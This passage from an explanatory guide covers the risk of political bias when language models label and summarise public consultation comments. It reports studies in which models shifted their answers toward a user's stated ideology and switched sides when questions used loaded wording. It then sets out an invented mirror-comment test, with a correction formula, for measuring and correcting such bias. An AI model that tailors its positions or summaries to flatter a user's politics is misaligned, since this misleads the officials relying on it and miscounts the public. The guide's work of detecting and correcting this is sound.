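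### When the model can see who is speaking

A model's position can also shift in response to information about the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of a user, followed by questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The biographies varied the user's race, gender, age, education and stated ideology. Ideology had by far the largest effect, and every model they analysed shifted towards the user's stated ideology.

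The open models adapted more to the user's politics. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points for six open models. It was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, the only two closed models with enough usable answers. If openness made no difference, the two closed models would have the two smallest gaps about one time in 28. The closed models were newer than most of the open ones, which could explain part of the difference, but Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from 2026, had the largest gap.

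A question's wording can change which side a model supports even when the prompt contains no biography. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Open models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%, but the closed models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-model average of 24.0%, while the other two closed models did so in at most 0.9%.

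These experiments varied the identity of the user, not of people whose comments the user pasted in, so they don't directly measure the risk in a consultation. If an ambiguous comment arrives with the name of a trade union or a party branch, the model may fill in the position usually associated with that group. A union member who disagrees with the union would then be counted on the wrong side. If the model has information about the politics of the official who asked for the summary, it might also adjust the summary to match them.

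An office can reduce both risks by removing names, organisations and party affiliations from comments before labelling, and by keeping information about its staff out of the prompt. If it needs to know, for instance, how many landlords objected, it can store the identities separately and reattach them afterwards. It can't remove loaded wording without rewriting the comment.

### Swapping the sides before use

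An office can test for carry-over on its own material. If it is consulting on a rent cap, for example, staff could take 100 real comments and write a mirror image of each, with the same length and tone but the opposite position. "A cap would let my family keep our home" becomes "A cap would force my family to sell our home". People should write these because a model may express one side's case less clearly, as GPT-3.5 did when Fulay and colleagues had it write right-leaning statements.

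The office then gives all 200 comments, without names, to one open and one closed model. Each comment goes into a separate conversation with the same instructions. The office also asks both models for their view of the cap, and in this invented example both answers support it.

| Result | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 100 comments for the cap | 14 | 4 |
| Errors on 100 comments against the cap | 16 | 12 |
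| Overall error rate | 15% | 8% |
| Pairs with an error only on the comment for the cap | 9 | 2 |
| Pairs with an error only on the comment against it | 11 | 10 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 82% | 4% |

The closed model is more accurate overall, but it misreads opponents three times as often as supporters, which favours the side the model itself takes. The open model makes more mistakes, but they are split almost evenly between the two groups.

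Which model gives the more accurate count depends on the real balance of opinion. Suppose every error puts a comment on the wrong side. If the comments are evenly divided, the closed model would count 54% as in favour and the open model 51%. If 80% are in favour, the closed model would count 79% and the open model only 72%, because its high error rate moves more comments out of the larger group than into it.

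The office can correct the count if it knows the error rates. Where a is the error rate on supporters' comments and b the error rate on opponents' comments,

true share in favour = (reported share − b) / (1 − a − b).

For the closed model and an evenly divided public, this gives (0.54 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.04 − 0.12) = 0.50. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the misread comments, so the summary may still omit their arguments.

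A test with a hundred pairs can detect only a large imbalance. If the closed model's true error rates matched those in the table, the office would need about 145 pairs for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the open model's two-point difference would take nearly 4,000 pairs.

To test summaries, the office can give the model seven comments for the cap and three against, then reverse the proportions, and count how many of the minority's arguments appear in each summary. An ordinary computer program can check that every quotation matches the speaker's exact words. Staff can test the effect of identity by attaching a union's name and then a landlord association's name to the same ambiguous comment and checking whether the model labels it differently. The office should repeat all these tests whenever the model or its settings change.
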